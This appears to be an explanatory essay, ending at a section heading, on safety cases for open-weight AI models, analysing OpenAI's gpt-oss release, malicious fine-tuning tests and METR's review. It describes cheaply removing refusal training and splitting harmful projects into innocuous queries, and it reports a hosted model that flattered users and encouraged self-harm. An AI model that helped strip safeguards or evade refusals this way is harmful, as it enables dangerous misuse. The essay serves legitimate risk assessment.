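# Safety cases for open-weight AI models after release

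## What a safety case is and what changes when weights are published

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further on new data. This further training, usually called fine-tuning, takes far less data and computing power than the original training, and it can change which requests the model refuses as well as what it is able to do. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes in its own language, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for malware.

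Most people use a model through a service. The weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. News stories often call such models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because most of these releases leave out the training data and process. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives several reasons for publishing weights: outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it. But although a developer can publish a closed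 model's weights at any time, it can never undo the release.

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and context. The practice grew up in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems. A safety case requires the company to do so, and the system is presumed unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) worked out how the method might apply to the most capable general-purpose models.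 They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work and that critics say they can give false assurance, though most practitioners think them effective.

### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate these parts using a hypothetical model with a trillion weights.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds: what the system is, who can use it and how, and which changes would call for a new safety case. In the illustration, anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The developer also allows for a year of better prompting and surrounding software after launch, plus additional training that uses more than a tenth of the computing spent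 on the main training run. If improvements exceed this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. The scope should also state whether the weights will be public.

The objectives define "safe enough". The imaginary developer commits to keeping the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Early safety cases would probably have to use cruder objectives, such as a limit on what the model can do.

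The arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. Here is a small claim tree, on the pattern of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for a model that its developer thinks too weak to cause a catastrophe:

- Top claim: in the stated setting, the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
  - Claim 1: a short list of abilities covers the ways in which the model could contribute to one, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Evidence: a risk identification report that outsiders have verified.
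  - Claim 2: a model below a set level of each ability (a "red line") could not cause serious harm. Evidence: the results of consulting named experts.
  - Claim 3: this model is below every red line, and will stay there with the improvements that the scope allows for. Evidence: capability tests, a report by external red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its faults) and a forecast of gains after launch.

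A reviewer has to check whether the three lower claims together establish the top one, and whether the evidence for each is strong enough. Publishing the weights affects claim 3 most. The developer decides how much further training a hosted model gets, but once the weights are published, other people can train the model further without telling anybody. If they exceed the allowance, the developer can write a new safety case, but that will not bring the model back within its limits.

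### What the operator of a hosted model can do after launch

Buhl and colleagues describe a good safety case as a living document. After launch, the developer should track whether its assumptions still hold, for instance whether the model refuses harmful requests as often as the tests suggested, and revise the case when somebody finds a new jailbreak, meaning a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals. This assumes that the developer can see how the model is used and act on what they find. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what closed developers can still do at that stage: update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage, or shut the system down. The table compares these powers, and a few related ones, with what remains of them after the weights are published.

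| Measure | Hosted model | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The operator screens all traffic | Anyone running a copy can switch the filter off |
| Monitor for misuse | The operator sees patterns across users | Nobody has a central view; the developer has only indirect signs |
| Identify and ban users | The operator can check identities and close accounts | Only download sites and hosting companies can do this, each for its own users |
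| Patch a fault | The operator can give every user the new version | The new version helps only those who adopt it |
| Withdraw the model | The operator ends the service or restores an older version | Existing copies go on working; halting downloads slows the spread |

The filters and monitors in the first two rows are service-side guardrails, which are run by whoever hosts the model and are not included in downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) describes such add-ons as trivial to disable but still useful. They protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and they give other companies something to build into their products. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can also run its own guardrails. Guardrails can therefore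 still protect some users after publication, but not in the cases that a safety argument about deliberate misuse has to cover, because a determined attacker will use a copy without the filter.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that show the difference in the last row of the table. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, when the paper was written. Casper and colleagues do not report a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b.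 If there had been one, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file and published a better model, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends as a way of making a harmful system obsolete sooner. Many ordinary users would have switched, but somebody who wanted the fault would have kept the old copy.

One safeguard that remains in the downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but this training is easy to undo. According to Casper and colleagues, when outside testers attack safeguards designed to resist such tampering, the best survive several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

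The difference between hosted and open models is less sharp than it appears in the table. Hosted models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell. But a host can fix these weaknesses once it notices them, which a publisher can't do for weights it has already released.

### Which safety arguments can still hold

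Buhl and colleagues list four arguments that an AI system will not cause serious harm: the system is not capable enough (inability), control measures would prevent the harm (control), the system reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). Publishing the weights weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

Publishing the weights weakens control arguments the most, at least where they depend on safeguards that the operator runs. Concordia AI's general framework for frontier models, written with Shanghai AI Lab, relies on three such safeguards for models in its middle risk zone, for example. These are identity checks for users, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues found that all three depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and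 model, so their version of the framework for open-weight models has to rely more on measures taken before release and on other organisations.

A trustworthiness argument applies to the model as published and gives little evidence about versions that other people make from it. Many users will run the model unmodified, and for them its good behaviour reduces the risk of accidents, but the argument offers almost no protection against deliberate misuse. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open-weight models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) that it does not count refusals as a durable safeguard because customers can train them away. A deference argument has the same limit, because a check by another AI system covers only the version it examined.

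Inability arguments hold up best after the weights are published, because a model's lack of a capability doesn't depend on anyone maintaining safeguards. But they become much harder to support. A developer can test a hosted model in the form in which people will use it. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues write, the assessment has to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, including what a well-resourced group could achieve by fine-tuning them. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one.

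Good evidence for such a claim therefore needs strong elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing. It also needs malicious fine-tuning by the developer's own testers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found tests of this kind only for gpt-oss. The other nine developers may have tested their models this way without documenting it, but a reader of a safety case can only weigh the evidence provided. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of its own.

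There is a further difficulty, and it seems to me the central one for open weights.

Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve and cross the capability thresholds. Developers will then have to argue that the dangerous abilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. The developer of a hosted model can rely on control to make that case, but the developer of an open-weight model mostly cannot. Progress in AI therefore weakens the argument that holds up best after weights are published.

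Buhl and colleagues allow a developer to argue from how a system compares with others. For open weights, this usually means arguing about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. A developer can make this argument without controlling the model after release. However, it shows less than an argument about total risk, because a release can add very little to a total that is already too high.

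### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon inability arguments stop holding depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag as of 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true lags are longer if companies reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, as they may have.

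Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months for the period from January 2026 to about May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from around the same time, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to the tests they can see. Three months is therefore probably the low end for general ability. The lag in cyberattack skill needs to be measured separately.

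The lag between hosted and open-weight models is useful for a safety case. By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, companies have usually been running similar hosted models for some months and have had a chance to see how people misuse them. Tse and colleagues suggest treating this misuse as an indirect signal of what people may be doing with downloaded models. It is a poor substitute for monitoring, but a developer can collect this evidence before publishing the weights.

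A limited search of news coverage and research papers found no formal safety case for an open-weight release. Thinking Machines calls its account a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". Developers still give reasons for publishing, and Buhl and colleagues observe that the reports released with new models arguably already contain inability arguments, but without the explicit structure. The AI cases below are therefore reconstructions from release reports, research papers and company policies.

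## How OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was safe to release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) is the official account of the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by OpenAI staff, describes the main safety experiments in more detail.

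Neither document is laid out as a safety case, but together they contain most of an inability argument. OpenAI argues that the model cannot reach "High" capability, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat.

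OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in the form it planned to release and found the model below High in all three areas. Testing might have ended there for a hosted model, but OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the published model. Its researchers therefore fine-tuned the model themselves to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested it again.

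### The argument as a chain of claims

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) had already set out a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It counts a system as unable to do something harmful only if the system could not do it even without safeguards. The template therefore suits open-weight models, whose developers have to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards.

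The template has four levels. The top level is the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The second level consists of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a data analyst with no security training uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in a country's critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so at the third level the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable exercises that require similar skills. For cyberattacks these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The fourth level is the evaluation.

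Each step down in the argument depends on a side-claim. The risk models have to cover the important dangers, the proxy tasks have to be good substitutes for real attacks, and the testers have to bring out the model's full capabilities. Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason such a claim might fail, and they want developers to include defeaters in the safety case.

Arranged in this way, OpenAI's argument looks roughly as follows:

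- Top claim: even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b stays below High capability in biology and in cybersecurity.
  - Risk models: in biology, a novice uses the model to create a known threat. In cybersecurity, advanced attackers use it to automate their operations and attack on a larger scale.
  - Proxy tasks: a model that cannot diagnose failed laboratory procedures, or cannot break into a simulated network, lacks skills that these attackers would need from it.
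  - Evaluation: the fine-tuned model falls short on these tasks, and on most tests it scores below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High.
  - Elicitation: OpenAI's fine-tuning brought out about as much as a capable attacker could.

OpenAI also claimed that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. This is a claim about marginal risk, and it could be true even if the top claim were false.

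OpenAI's argument has no counterpart to the template's branch on novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which nobody has thought of yet, from conventional ones, which a developer can list and test for. Testing cannot cover novel attacks, so the template relies on the developer to watch for them after launch, revise the safety case, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that this last step does not work for open models, and that a safety case for one may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure, but they offer no substitute for the missing branch, and it is hard to see what one would be.

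OpenAI's argument also depends on its choice of cyber risk model. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to begin with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot support a simple attack is unlikely to support a harder one. OpenAI instead based its High threshold on advanced attackers, because it expects them to cause most catastrophic cyber harm. That threshold is defensible for catastrophic harm, but a model rated below High could still be of real help to amateur criminals.

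### How OpenAI fine-tuned its own model to be dangerous

Wallace and colleagues considered a technically skilled attacker with a large computing budget who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. They assumed the attacker had OpenAI's best training methods.

The first stage was compliance training, after which the model refused almost no harmful requests and scored about as well as before on a test of graduate-level science. Refused questions earn no marks, so without this stage, low scores on later tests might have reflected refusals instead of inability.

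The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers also built a training set for that skill by having o3 insert errors into real procedures. The model learned to find these errors.

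For cybersecurity, the researchers trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a command-line environment with standard security tools and could browse the web, apart from sites that published the solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use as the final test.

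OpenAI did not do the same for AI self-improvement. It judged that the model was far below High in that area and that a little more training would not change this, because the original training already included many software and research tasks.

### What the fine-tuned model could do in biology

OpenAI reports five biology tests and gives a human score for each. The table shows where the fine-tuned model came out.

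| Test | What it measures | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Knowledge of the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people outside the field rarely have | 63% (a strong PhD expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
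| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median expert); 54% (higher expert baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished procedure that an expert has personally used | 36.4% (a strong PhD expert) | Below |

The model did well on knowledge but fell short when it had to work out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The claim that it was below High in biology depends heavily on the last two rows. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this release, partly because ProtocolQA uses published procedures that a model may have seen during training. The new test has 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own lab work, and twelve PhD experts took it to provide the human score.

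Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on their other biology tests. OpenAI, by contrast, ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge too. The two documents use slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain why their tacit knowledge results differ.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further sets of questions with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the strongest open-weight model SecureBio had for comparison. In manual tests and longer design tasks, SecureBio judged the fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

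The researchers also looked for easy ways to improve the model's scores. They had many copies answer the same question and took the most common answer, but this did not help. Most of the improvement in biology had come from stopping the model's refusals and giving it a browser.

### What it could do in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning helped much less here, raising the score on the professional capture-the-flag challenges by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

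Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so training had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, because the model didn't use it 74% of the time and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from abandoning promising approaches too early, losing time on slow commands and mishandling tools, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The researchers tried several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four points.

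The harder test was a set of five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker has to chain several steps together. In one, an online shop, the model must exploit a series of weaknesses and move from machine to machine. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on all five. The two documents give different results for tests with hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success, while OpenAI states that no model solved any scenario.

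A score of zero is good evidence that a model can't complete an attack, but it doesn't measure how far the model was from succeeding. A model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. Since o3 also scored zero, the ranges can't show how far behind it the fine-tuned gpt-oss was.

An attacker can also simply try again. To find out how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores on the professional challenges:

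pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 1, the attempts would be independent. The further α falls below 1, the less each retry adds. With a hypothetical p of 20%, the model would need six or seven independent attempts to reach a pass@k of 75%, but more than 360 attempts if α were about 0.31.

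The researchers estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They call the method naive, and the figure is an extrapolation, since OpenAI's main scores come from only 16 attempts at each challenge. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert the defenders. But, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws can work on private machines, where nobody sees the failures. For that attacker, the obstacle to making 367 attempts is the cost of computing, which tends to fall. The safety argument could therefore weaken after release even if nobody changes the model.

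### Does the conclusion follow?

The most important step in the argument is comparing gpt-oss with o3. If o3 is below the High threshold and the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below o3, then gpt-oss is also below the threshold. The comparison was reasonably fair to both models. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, and they gave gpt-oss extra training specific to the test areas.

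There was little room between o3 and the High threshold in biology. METR, one of the outside reviewers, describes o3 as close to the threshold, and in July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on average in SecureBio's question sets, and some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide. Even if OpenAI ranked the models correctly, the safety margin could therefore be very thin. This possibility supports the view of Tse and colleagues that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured score, because OpenAI could not tighten the controls later if it had misjudged the margin.

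The proxy tasks are another weak point. Most of the biology tests were harmless, and only the long-form questions drew many refusals from the released model. Harmless proxies are sensible because testing a model shouldn't require building a weapon, but they don't directly measure what OpenAI claims. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much the model helps a novice, while its tests compare the model with PhD scientists. A model that can't find the error in a procedure would probably be bad at guiding a novice through lab work, so it is plausible that a model that does poorly on these tests falls below High. Only a study of novices working with the model would test this directly. Goemans and colleagues list such studies as a possible form of evaluation, and warn that they are expensive and hard to do well.

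Wallace and colleagues point out that a poor score on these cybersecurity tests is a strong sign that the model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, although a good score would not prove High capability. OpenAI's argument relies only on the inference from poor scores, so the cyber half of the case seems to me stronger than the biology half, at least for attacks that the model would have to run by itself.

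It is also unclear whether the fine-tuning went far enough. An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but tests produce lower limits. OpenAI says its own cyber results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as small and incomplete and the software around the model as basic, and they suggest that an attacker might get further by improving either. Their cyber training set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Goemans and colleagues anticipate that a state could have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that no developer can match, and they propose setting the threshold low enough to allow for the difference. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against o3, which left little margin for this.

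There is also no agreed standard for how hard a developer should try in this kind of test, and Casper and colleagues found no established procedure for running one. Results can change with the details of the training run. Most research has focused on fine-tuning, and much less is known about other ways to alter a model. OpenAI tested more thoroughly than other developers of open models had reported doing at the time, but those developers had set a low standard.

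To test the claim about other open models, Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, none of which they fine-tuned. The comparison is uneven, but this mostly strengthens OpenAI's case. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss is only slightly ahead of rivals that were not fine-tuned, fine-tuning the rivals would presumably close some of the gap, and the release would add even less to what open models can already do than the scores suggest.

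A better objection is that gpt-oss was furthest ahead of the other open models on a skill that OpenAI considers a bottleneck. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to test hands-on knowledge that is not available online, and both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the original beat all three rivals on it by a statistically significant margin. On ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge and the long-form questions, at least one rival came close to the fine-tuned model. Test scores also leave out practical matters such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, as Wallace and colleagues note, and gpt-oss is easy to run because it needs only one graphics processor.

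In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that its results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract of the 2026 conference version is more confident, concluding that the net new harm from the release "is limited". The experiments measured capability, so a conclusion about harm requires a further inference.

### What METR reviewed

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

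One urgent recommendation that OpenAI turned down was to leave ProtocolQA out of the decision because the test reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, since no other test provided the same safety signal. OpenAI also turned down an urgent recommendation to let the model generate several candidate answers and pick the best in every test. It had tried this in part and expected little benefit from doing the rest.

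METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert score on three of OpenAI's four existing biology tests and failed only ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have changed the result. An earlier version of the test had in fact overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the training data on faulty procedures in response to METR's advice.

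METR reports that OpenAI counts 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR regards as only partially addressed.

METR asked which expert scores a model would have to beat before OpenAI classed it as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The top claim of OpenAI's argument is that gpt-oss stays below the threshold for High, but nobody outside the company can check where that threshold is. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below experts on two tests, but not whether passing one of them would have stopped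 the release.

OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or add a test, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. A controlled laboratory study with novices would have been hard to fit within those limits. The reviewers first received material that included an early draft of the paper and results from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR could not compare its advice with the gpt-oss results until OpenAI published them.

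METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared the published paper with the confidential draft on thresholds. METR says that its conclusions did not change.

METR says its review did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to judge whether the thresholds were justified or what an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed could achieve.

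## The attacker that the gpt-oss argument assumed

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss-120b stays below High capability holds only against an attacker with limited resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, could collect training data in a dangerous field, and could spend, for example, seven figures in US dollars on computing. This attacker did not have the expertise or computing power to train such a model from scratch.

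An inability claim is meaningful only with limits of this kind. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so someone with unlimited money, data and skill could in principle make any large model dangerous, even one that started as random numbers. Someone with no resources can only use the model as it comes, and between these extremes, what people can make it do depends on the resources they have. "The model cannot do this" is therefore shorthand for "nobody with this budget can make the model do this", where the budget includes skill, data, tools and time as well as money.

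### What the budget has to cover

METR had asked OpenAI what computing, expertise and data it assumed attackers with few resources would have. METR marked the request as urgent and later accepted the description above as an answer, although that description is of an attacker with a lot of resources and leaves several things unspecified.

A "seven-figure" budget could be anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and the amount determines whether the attacker could pay for the computing to train a model like gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that the training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. In October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, $1 million buys about 365,000 chip-hours, and the whole run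 would cost about $5.8 million. The argument assumes that the attacker cannot afford such a run, but an attacker with $9 million could pay for the computing. That attacker would still need expertise, data and money for the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

It is hard to say how much expertise OpenAI's biology argument assumes, because the High threshold concerns a novice who uses the model, while the attacker in the experiments is an expert who fine-tunes it. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, which they see as a reason to trust their upper bound. But a novice doesn't need that expertise if an expert has already fine-tuned the model and put it online.

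The researchers combined public biology datasets with internal ones, and an attacker might have better or worse data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder an attacker. OpenAI also did not test the effect of training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the gain would be small. In their biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology data. They still list this kind of extra training as something that might make the model more capable.

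An attacker can also get help from other models. OpenAI used o3 to create training data, and an attacker could use whatever model is best at the time. They could also split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, send the difficult ones to a strong hosted model, and leave the rest to an open-weight model that never refuses. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what someone could get from a hosted model this way, but they tested it alone and did not test gpt-oss working with a stronger model.

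The number of attempts matters in two ways. One attacker can run the model hundreds of times on the same task, as in OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts. Many attackers can also try to modify the weights, each with different data and training settings. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of making the model dangerous, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. A developer that tests with one team sees the result of only one such effort, although OpenAI's team was probably better than most.

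Researchers have no agreed unit for the effort an attack takes. Casper and colleagues list several measures in use: training steps, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), computing, and human effort. A safeguard that looks strong by one measure may look weak by another, since thousands of training steps can take very little computing.

OpenAI's description doesn't include the time since release. That time affects every other part of the budget, because chips get cheaper, methods spread, and other models get better at helping.

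### Individuals, criminal groups and states

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to help companies protect unpublished weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the theft of research ideas. The scale has five categories, each defined by the people, time and money that go into one operation. The lowest is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The table shows the other four and how much computing each budget would buy if the attacker spent it all on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour.

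| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | H100-hours | Compared with training gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 3,650 | 0.2% |
| Criminal group | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 365,000 | 17% |
| State, standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 3.65 million | 1.7 times |
| State, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 365 million | 174 times |

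An individual with $10,000 can easily afford to remove a model's refusals, but probably can't afford to train it extensively in a new field. Their main advantage is that they can download other people's modified models for free.

A criminal group with a million dollars comes closest to the attacker OpenAI had in mind. It could pay for further training equal to about 17% of the original run. Buhl and colleagues allow for further training of around a tenth of the main run. For gpt-oss-120b, that would cost about $575,000, so such an attacker could exceed the allowance on the day of release.

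For a state, access to gpt-oss matters much less. Even a standard state operation could pay for the computing to train a similar model, and a state with its own chips and staff would pay less than the table suggests. RAND makes this point about cyberattacks, where one more operation adds little cost for an organisation that has already built up the capability. A published model saves such an organisation some time, but an inability claim about gpt-oss is weak evidence of what a state could do with AI.

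The scale helps put a sum of money in context, but it is less useful for judging skill. RAND's categories describe people who are good at breaking into organisations, and nobody needs to break in to get published weights. The relevant skills are machine learning and, depending on the threat, laboratory biology or hacking. RAND also ranks the categories in a single order, with each having all the abilities of those below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, and it makes OpenAI's attacker hard to place. The attacker's money puts it between a criminal group and a standard state operation, but Wallace and colleagues gave it OpenAI's best training methods, which fits RAND's top category, where expertise is years ahead of what is public. A safety case for open weights would do better to state each part of the budget separately.

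Ranking attackers by their own resources has another problem. If a criminal group spends a million dollars fine-tuning a model and it leaks, an amateur can get the same model for free. The budget that matters is therefore the largest that anyone, attacker or not, will spend on a version that others can download.

### An honest company with a larger budget

In a footnote to its review, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up might want a better research assistant and have no harmful purpose. According to METR, OpenAI's threat model left this case out, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it.

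Wallace and colleagues recognise that training a model for ordinary science or security work can also give it dangerous abilities, but they do not consider a larger budget than the one they assumed. A funded company may have its own laboratory records, staff who can grade the model's answers, and a commercial reason to keep improving the model for years. OpenAI's biology argument draws support from the weakness of gpt-oss at finding out why a procedure has failed, but a laboratory would very much want a model to be good at this.

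Suppose the start-up succeeds and adds its own refusal training before it publishes the model. An attacker then only has to remove the refusals, and could do so for a few hundred dollars. The result would be a model that OpenAI's million-dollar attacker could not have made. OpenAI's claim would still be true of the attacker it described, but attackers would have access to a model that the claim does not cover.

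Companies already publish retrained versions of other developers' models. Wallace and colleagues cite R1-1776, an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek-R1 from the AI search company Perplexity. This example shows that a company may pay to retrain another developer's model and then give the result away. Perplexity's retraining changed which questions the model answers, so it is not evidence that retraining has made a model dangerous.

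OpenAI could reply that the start-up should answer for its own release. That seems fair, and a safety case can exclude from its scope versions that need a case of their own. But the exclusion helps only if the start-up writes one, and OpenAI cannot check whether it does. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. The start-up could also have begun with a rival's open-weight model, and then OpenAI's release would have added little. That depends on how good the rival models are, and in OpenAI's own tests gpt-oss was better than them at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

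### Why a fixed sum buys more each year

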